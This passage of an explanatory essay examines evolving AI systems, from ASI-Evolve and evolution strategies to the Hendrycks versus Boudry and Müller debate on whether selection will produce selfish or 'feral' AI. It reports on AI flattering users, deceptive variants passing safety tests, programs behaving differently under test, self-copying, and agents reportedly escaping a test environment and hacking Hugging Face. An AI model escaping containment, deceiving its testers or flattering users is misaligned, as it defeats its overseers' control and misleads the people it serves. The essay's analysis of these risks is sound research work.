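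The best of the five raised the average score by 0.97 points over DeltaNet, compared with 0.34 points for Mamba2, a design by human researchers. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* describes the system as nearly three times faster at improving itself, but the threefold difference is in the size of the gain, not the speed. The gain is also less impressive on tests that played no part in the search:

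| Design | Average on tests used in the search | Average on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 |
| Evolved design with the best overall average | 57.28 | 44.99 |
| Evolved design with the best average on other tests | 56.59 | 45.40 |

The design with the best overall average was 1.52 points ahead of DeltaNet on the tests that guided the search, but only 0.25 points ahead on the other tests. Some of its advantage therefore seems to come from suiting the tests that guided the search.

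ASI-Evolve wrote rules for cleaning a large collection of academic text used as training data. Networks trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.13 over 18 tests, compared with 40.17 for the original text and 42.42 for the best of the other collections. Most of the gain came from a few tests of knowledge, including MMLU, where the score rose from 27.5% to 46.1%. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so the network trained on the original text did little better than guessing. Scores on several other tests fell slightly.

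New training methods were compared with GRPO, a common way to train language models by reward. After 300 rounds, ten new methods had beaten GRPO in small trials, and three of these gave significant improvements in a larger model. The biggest gain was on a mathematics competition, where the score rose from 67.5% to 80.0%. If the test has 40 questions, which would explain why all its scores are multiples of 2.5%, that gain is five more correct answers.

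Xu and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered on an easier problem, fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The full system matched the best known result in as few as 17 rounds. Without the library, the search started slowly but later improved well. Without the analyzer, it started well but then made little progress for a long time. They ran each version only three times.

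Network designs take far more computing to test than circles, since every candidate requires hours of training on specialised chips. With 1,350 candidates, the total must run to thousands of chip-hours even before the larger tests. New Atlas reports that the researchers have not given details of the energy costs.

### Evolution instead of gradient descent

Gradient descent trained the language models that write the mutations in all these systems. Evolution can train neural networks too, and one common method is called an *evolution strategy*. It makes many copies of a network, adds small random changes to the parameters of each copy, and scores them all. It then moves the original network towards the changes that scored well:

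new parameters = old parameters + step size × average of (score × change)

The one-parameter network from the first section had an error of (w − 3)². Suppose w is 0 and the score is the error with a minus sign. A change of +0.1 scores −8.41 and a change of −0.1 scores −9.61. Multiplying each score by its change and taking the average gives 0.06, so w should rise. Dividing by 0.1² gives 6, which is exactly how steeply the error falls at w = 0, so the evolution strategy has estimated the slope from the scores without calculating a derivative.

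Two trials are enough to estimate the slope of the error when a network has one parameter. With a billion parameters, each random change tests only one direction out of a billion, while backpropagation calculates every slope using a few times the computation needed to run the network once. Evolution is more competitive when slopes are hard to calculate, as when a network plays a long game and the only feedback is the final score.

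In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI compared an evolution strategy with a standard gradient method on Atari video games. With about the same total computation, the evolution strategy did better on 23 games and worse on 28. It needed more play, but less computation per game because it didn't use backpropagation. It was also easy to divide among hundreds of processors, which cut the training time from a day to an hour. In the same year, Felipe Such and colleagues at Uber used a simple genetic algorithm to evolve game-playing networks with over four million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards.

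Researchers long assumed that this approach could not work for networks with billions of parameters. In 2025, Xin Qiu and colleagues used an evolution strategy with a population of only 30 to fine-tune language models with up to eight billion parameters. Fine-tuning is further training for a model that has already learned from a large amount of text. On one task, combining a set of numbers to reach a target, evolution did better than two standard reinforcement learning methods for the same number of scored sample answers. That doesn't quite equalise computation, but it probably favours the reinforcement learning methods, because they also have to calculate slopes for each answer.

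Thirty random directions out of billions should reveal almost nothing about the full slope. A likely explanation for this result is that a trained model already has most of the abilities it needs, and many small changes to its parameters will bring them out. If so, the result depends on the earlier training by gradient descent. Later in 2025, Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues used an evolution strategy with very large populations to train a language model from scratch. It was far smaller than the leading models, none of which has been trained by evolution.

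### How much of this is evolution?

All these systems are evolutionary algorithms, and all are examples of breeding because people choose the goal and write or approve the test.

The mutations also draw on human knowledge. Xu and colleagues traced the sources of ASI-Evolve's ideas for network designs and found that about 52% came from the library of human research, 38% came from the system's own earlier experiments, and 10% were new. Only about seven of the 105 successful designs (6.6%) were new. Even the new ideas came from a language model that had learned from human writing.

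According to New Atlas, Xu Weixian, who led the work, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr, "We don't pursue 'blind evolution' without human guidance." He said that people always propose an experiment's purpose and core ideas, and that the system explores quickly in the direction they choose.

People may also have to do a lot of work during the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but they were experts with plenty of practice, and they found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem.

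Evolution still contributes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the same language model solved 20% of the SWE-bench tasks with the first agent's code and 50% with the evolved code, and nobody specified which tools it should build. But the model could already read, write and program. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with better language models, so much of its progress will come from the gradient descent that trains those models.

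These results support a modest version of the breeding reading, in which evolution improves the parts of an AI system that can be clearly tested. They are weak evidence that evolution could produce general competence without starting from a generally competent model. They provide no evidence about the hands-off reading, since people guided all of these searches.

### Has anyone met the challenge?

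AlphaEvolve's programs easily pass Yampolskiy's test, which is that the work would take a programmer an hour. It is less clear whether they start from scratch. Novikov and colleagues allow a starting program that does almost nothing, such as a function that always returns the same number. For the commercial version, however, Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* advises users to supply code that already works correctly and only needs to perform better. The Darwin Gödel Machine started with a working agent, and ASI-Evolve started with DeltaNet.

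They all fail the condition "without human help". Setting the goal perhaps shouldn't count as help, because a human programmer also has to be told what to write. But a language model trained on an enormous amount of human code is a great deal of help, and so are a library of research papers and hints from experts. Language models can also write many programs that would take a programmer an hour, at the first attempt and without evolution, so evolving such a program no longer shows much about evolution.

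Nobody has clearly met Yampolskiy's challenge as he worded it. The Google experiment may come closest. Without using a language model, it evolved random bytes into programs that copied themselves and calculated polynomials. Fitting both abilities into 32 bytes of machine code could well take a good programmer an hour. But people supplied the set of polynomials, graded from easy to hard, and Yampolskiy would probably call the programs toys.

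His guess about the future was more accurate than his challenge might suggest. Capable AI did make it possible to evolve useful software, although mainly by improving the mutations. It has also begun to help with the fitness function, since ASI-Evolve's scores for network designs included a language model's assessment of how original and efficient each design was.

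## Are AI systems already subject to natural selection?

People also copy, change and discard AI models in ordinary commercial use, without running an evolutionary algorithm. A developer releases a model and later replaces it with a successor that reuses much of its design, code and training data. Some developers publish a model's parameters, which makes it an *open-weight* model. Anyone can then create variants by fine-tuning it, merging its parameters with another model's, or attaching an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters that changes its behaviour. Popular variants become the starting point for new ones, and most of the others fall out of use.

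AI models roughly satisfy Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They differ, some leave more copies and successors than others, and successors resemble the models they came from. Selection can't act among identical copies of one model, so evolution happens across successive versions. People still do most of the copying, which would not satisfy Bodmer's demand for replication without human help, but Lewontin's conditions don't specify who does the copying.

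Many people help select AI systems. Developers use tests to choose which version to release, companies choose which models to buy, hobbyists choose which to modify, and governments can forbid some uses. The dispute is mainly about which traits these choices will favour.

### Competition and selfish traits

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems. Competition will push companies and governments to adopt the most effective AI agents they can get and to hand over more and more decisions to them. He expects the most effective agents to "be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". Those agents will spread, and later ones will inherit their traits. In nature, altruism evolves mainly between relatives or where favours are likely to be returned, and he doubts that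 either condition will hold between people and far more capable AI systems.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) uses "selfish" in an unusually broad sense, for any trait that expands the influence of AI systems at the expense of humans. An AI system that helps engineers build a more intelligent but less understandable successor has behaved selfishly in this sense, even if it doesn't want anything, because people lose some control.

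Hendrycks's evidence comes partly from the history of AI. Over several decades, developers moved from programs with rules that people could read to neural networks that nobody fully understands. They switched because the networks worked better, even though they were less transparent. This is a good example of competition spreading a trait that few people wanted. It is much weaker evidence that competition will spread deception or a drive for power, because buyers have more reason to avoid a deceptive system than an opaque one.

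### Darwinian spaces

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He starts from Lewontin's minimal definition, which covers breeding as well as evolution in the wild. But his conclusion, that selection tends to produce selfish creatures, is based on evolution in the wild, where nobody directs the process.

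Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether a population evolves, but it greatly affects what the population evolves into. Dogs, for example, meet Lewontin's conditions, but many breeds have become meek and obedient because people often kill dogs that attack humans or stop them from breeding.

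To describe such differences, they use the "Darwinian spaces" that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith introduced in a 2009 book. He treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree and gives each population a position along several dimensions:

- **Fidelity:** how accurately offspring copy their parents. Copying should be very accurate, but not perfect.
- **Smoothness of the fitness landscape:** whether small changes usually have small effects on fitness.
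- **Reproductive specialisation:** whether only certain parts reproduce, as egg and sperm cells do in animals.
- **Dependence on intrinsic features:** whether success comes from an individual's own characteristics instead of luck.

Populations that score well on all of these, and have plenty of variation, are "paradigmatic" cases of Darwinian evolution. Others are marginal, such as empires, which grow at different rates but don't clearly reproduce, and most computer viruses, which reproduce but don't mutate.

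Boudry and Friederich consider two further dimensions. The first is the path of inheritance. Animals inherit nearly everything from their parents, whereas a company can copy an idea from a rival's product. If every developer copies a useful feature within months, the model that had it first gains little, and selection between lineages has less effect. The second dimension, which they regard as the most important one for AI, is how far intelligent agents direct the process, by choosing either which changes to make or which variants to keep. The table places four populations on both dimensions.

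| Population | Source of variation | Path of inheritance | What determines reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | Undirected mutation and recombination | Parents | Survival and mating |
| Dogs | Undirected mutation and recombination | Parents | Mostly breeders' choices |
| Avida programs | Random copying errors | One parent | Copying speed, with rewards that people chose |
| Commercial AI models | Mostly engineers' planned changes, some of them large | Earlier models, rivals' ideas and published research | Developers, customers and regulators |

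Wild animals are the most Darwinian of the four and commercial AI models the least. Avida is harder to place because its programs copy themselves and mutate randomly, and nobody selects them individually, but people decided that programs would receive processor time for performing logic functions. Tierra, where programs received no such rewards, is closer to wild animals.

Boudry and Friederich conclude that domestication is the best model for AI so far. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. Developers control which AI systems have successors. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models and making slightly different copies of itself. An animal population goes *feral* when it escapes and breeds without supervision.

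A domesticated system can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill while keeping full control of their reproduction. Hendrycks could therefore accept every placement in the table and still expect bad results if the people who select the systems want the wrong things or can't see what they are choosing.

### What customers reward

Boudry and Friederich answer the worry about competition with examples from other risky technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want safety, governments regulate it and a safety failure can ruin an airline. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed failures in Pan Am's security, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer as the industry developed, although some critics had expected competition to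 lower its safety standards.

They admit that AI is different in two ways. It has so many uses that regulators can't list everything that might go wrong, and engineers don't understand neural networks as well as they understand aeroplanes. But they reply that systems with many uses will also face many kinds of test, and that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genetics. (Breeding did sometimes go wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous.)

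The comparison with airlines holds only if the defect harms the customers. A passenger on an unsafe plane may die, but a company can profit from an AI system that harms somebody else. Users may also like a trait that is bad for them, such as flattery.

Suppose 20% of the variants of an open-weight model flatter their users, and these variants are popular enough to leave an average of 1.5 successors each while the others leave 1.0. If successors always inherit the trait, the flatterers' share rises to 27% after one round and 65% after five. If people instead train the flattery out of half the successors that would have inherited it, the share falls from 20% to 14% after one round and to below 4% after five.

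Hendrycks's case is like the first calculation, and Boudry and Friederich's is like the second. Both are domestication because people choose the variants. But in the first, the population fills up with flatterers without anyone planning it. Darwin called this "unconscious selection" in farm animals, and it can produce results that none of the breeders wanted.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that "evolvable AI" may emerge soon, meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, contrasts two scenarios. In the *breeder* scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In the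 *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and human control erodes.

Müller and his co-authors suggest that the ecosystem scenario could be a new major evolutionary transition, comparable to the origin of multicellular life. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight earlier transitions in nearly four billion years. Müller and his co-authors draw their evidence from digital organisms, such as the parasites and cheats in Tierra, and from biology. The rabies virus is vastly less intelligent than the mammals it infects, yet it changes their behaviour in ways that help it spread. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports another of their examples, cyanobacteria, which filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier forms of life. A population of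 replicating AI systems could likewise do great harm without being clever or hostile.

They also think AI could evolve much faster than animals. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, such systems could pass on what they had learned and redesign themselves instead of waiting for lucky mutations. Boudry and Friederich had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same possibility. They argue that if an AI system plans its own successors, its evolution isn't blind, and there is less reason to expect the instincts that blind selection gives animals.

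Boudry answered the PNAS paper with a letter titled "Domesticated, not feral" and set out his case at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He agrees that the ecosystem scenario would be dangerous, but denies that we are close to it. Müller and his co-authors had described the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, as a step towards such an ecosystem. Boudry rightly answers that this is still breeding, because people chose the tests that decide which agents reproduce. A 2026 press release from KVAB, the Flemish academy to which Steels belongs, is titled *AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI*. It describes selection as depending on how useful agents are to their users, which is also closer to breeding than to an ecosystem.

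Open-weight models are a harder case, because no single company controls them. Müller and his co-authors argue that selection among these models looks more like ecology than farming, with thousands of users and competitors shaping what survives. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a social media platform may select for engagement, and criminals for the ability to get past filters. Boudry replies that thousands of independent farmers bred the medieval varieties of crops, and nobody calls that natural selection. He adds that people with different tastes will select for different traits in AI systems, as they did in dogs, which makes it less likely that all the systems will become selfish. That second argument works where tastes differ, but not for a trait that nearly every selector rewards, and engagement may be one.

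### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and his co-authors object more specifically to the comparison with farm animals. Breeders selected cows for milk and maize for large ears, and neither trait helps the cow or the maize escape human control. AI developers select for cognitive capacity, the trait people rely on to stay in control.

Boudry's counterexample is chess. Programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and the programs now beat every grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control than before. This shows that a narrow skill can grow without becoming a threat, but it is weaker evidence about systems selected for general competence, since a chess program can't reason about the people who run it. Even when a system is intelligent enough to escape, though, selection doesn't favour trying to escape if escaping doesn't lead to more copies.

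Testing is the weakest point of domestication. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) argues that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, or "phenotype", and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* grants this but says that dog breeders were in the same position until recently.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of a model, of which 100 have some harmful tendency. Tests expose it in 90 of them, and the developer drops those. The harmful share falls from 10% to 1.1%, but the ten harmful versions that remain all pass the tests. If their tendency brings no advantage, they stay at about 1.1%. If it lets them leave 10% more successors than the safe versions in each round, and the tests never improve, they will be the majority after 48 rounds. No commercial model has had that many major generations, and developers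 do improve their tests, but variants of open-weight models can appear much more quickly.

Boudry doubts that deception can spread in this way. He regards deceptive answers from language models as imitations of human writing, and says that whether a model deceives anyone has no effect on its future propagation. This conflicts with his earlier essay, where he reassures readers that developers retrain models that behave deceptively and select against deception in later releases. If that is true, a model that deceives without getting caught is more likely to have successors like itself than one that gets caught.

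Boudry and Friederich had also argued that a system would have to be selfish already before it would hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. That may be true of deliberate deception, but programs without intentions can also evolve to behave differently in tests. In a 2026 experiment by Cicala and colleagues, self-copying programs also calculated polynomials, and some evolved to skip the copying during tests because it wasted time there. For something similar to happen with commercial models, behaving well only in tests would have to be heritable and give them a selective advantage. Müller and colleagues do not show that such behavior has spread through selection.

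### How close is the ecosystem scenario?

Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, but accept that evolution did not produce this ability. They argue that the ability could still lead to uncontrolled evolution.

A reader of Boudry's second essay offered a more dramatic example. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader thinks this erases the boundary between domesticated and feral. The incident shows that containment can fail. But a dog that escapes and bites someone is not feral in the biological sense until it breeds without supervision, and the agents would likewise have to leave modified descendants that go on copying themselves.

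If AI systems did go feral, both sides expect them to be hard to eliminate. Any imperfect method of control would leave behind the variants that resist it best, as antibiotics do with bacteria. Boudry nevertheless expects a long arms race instead of a catastrophe. He points out that defenders have kept computer viruses in check for decades, and that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

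The record with computer viruses is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Boudry and Friederich themselves observe, most viruses don't mutate, so defenders have mainly been competing with the people who write them. Parasites are a better comparison for as long as AI systems depend on people. The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller and his co-authors acknowledge that people still provide all the maintenance. A program that killed the people who run its power stations would not last long, but selection has no foresight and wouldn't necessarily prevent one from evolving.

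Since nobody can say how close the danger is, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that the principle doesn't account for what people lose by avoiding a technology. He blames it for deaths from air pollution that nuclear power would have prevented and for blindness that genetically modified rice could have prevented. But he allows an exception for irreversible catastrophes and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides agree on the most important measure and differ mainly over how urgent it is.

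A ban needs some way to tell when a system has become evolvable. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check five things:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances on its own;
- whether changes to its prompts, memories, tools or parameters persist in later versions;
- whether it can produce variants, for example by rewriting or merging itself;
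- whether rewards, sales, user engagement or the evasion of controls favour some variants over others;
- whether it can reach browsers, cloud computers, robots or other outside resources.

Many commercial agents already use browsers and compete for sales, so whether they are subject to natural selection would often depend on copying and inheritance. Rana and Singh cite the agent Continual Harness, which can refine its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run. They want developers of high-impact agents to record each system's ancestry and to meet conditions such as allowing no unsupervised deployment and not letting agents acquire cloud computing on their own.

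Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but the ones they list are mostly bans and safeguards, and none sets a limit on how much selection is acceptable. With ancestry records, auditors could use Price's equation to calculate the amount of selection by measuring how a trait such as deceptiveness varies with the number of successors a system leaves. In the flattery example, an auditor would see the share rise from 20% to 27% in one round and could step in before it reached 65%.

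### Would it make them more intelligent?

Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich, and Müller and his co-authors all accept that AI systems can undergo selection. None of them shows that selection without human direction would make AI systems more intelligent. Boudry and Friederich reject the old idea that evolution drives life towards greater perfection. They attribute that idea to early predictions such as the one by Samuel Butler, who in 1863 expected machines to end up ruling over people.

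Hendrycks and the PNAS paper both predict that AI systems will become more capable, but largely because developers and customers want capable systems, which is artificial selection. The evidence for the ecosystem scenario is mostly about cheating and parasitism, and Tierra's parasites succeeded by becoming shorter than their hosts. The rabies example suggests that a program that copies itself could spread very well without becoming clever.

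The size of more intelligent models would also put them at a disadvantage in a feral population. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, 125 times as much as a model with eight billion. The larger model takes longer to copy and fits on far fewer computers. It would have to be much better at obtaining computers to leave as many copies, and nobody has measured whether it would be.

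Müller and his co-authors suggest that the critical milestone is when evolvable AI becomes complex enough to evolve still greater complexity. According to The Brighter Side of News, they acknowledge that AI has not yet achieved open-ended evolution and attribute this to rules about deployment. But the programs in Avida, which no deployment rule restricted, stopped evolving new functions once they had received every reward.
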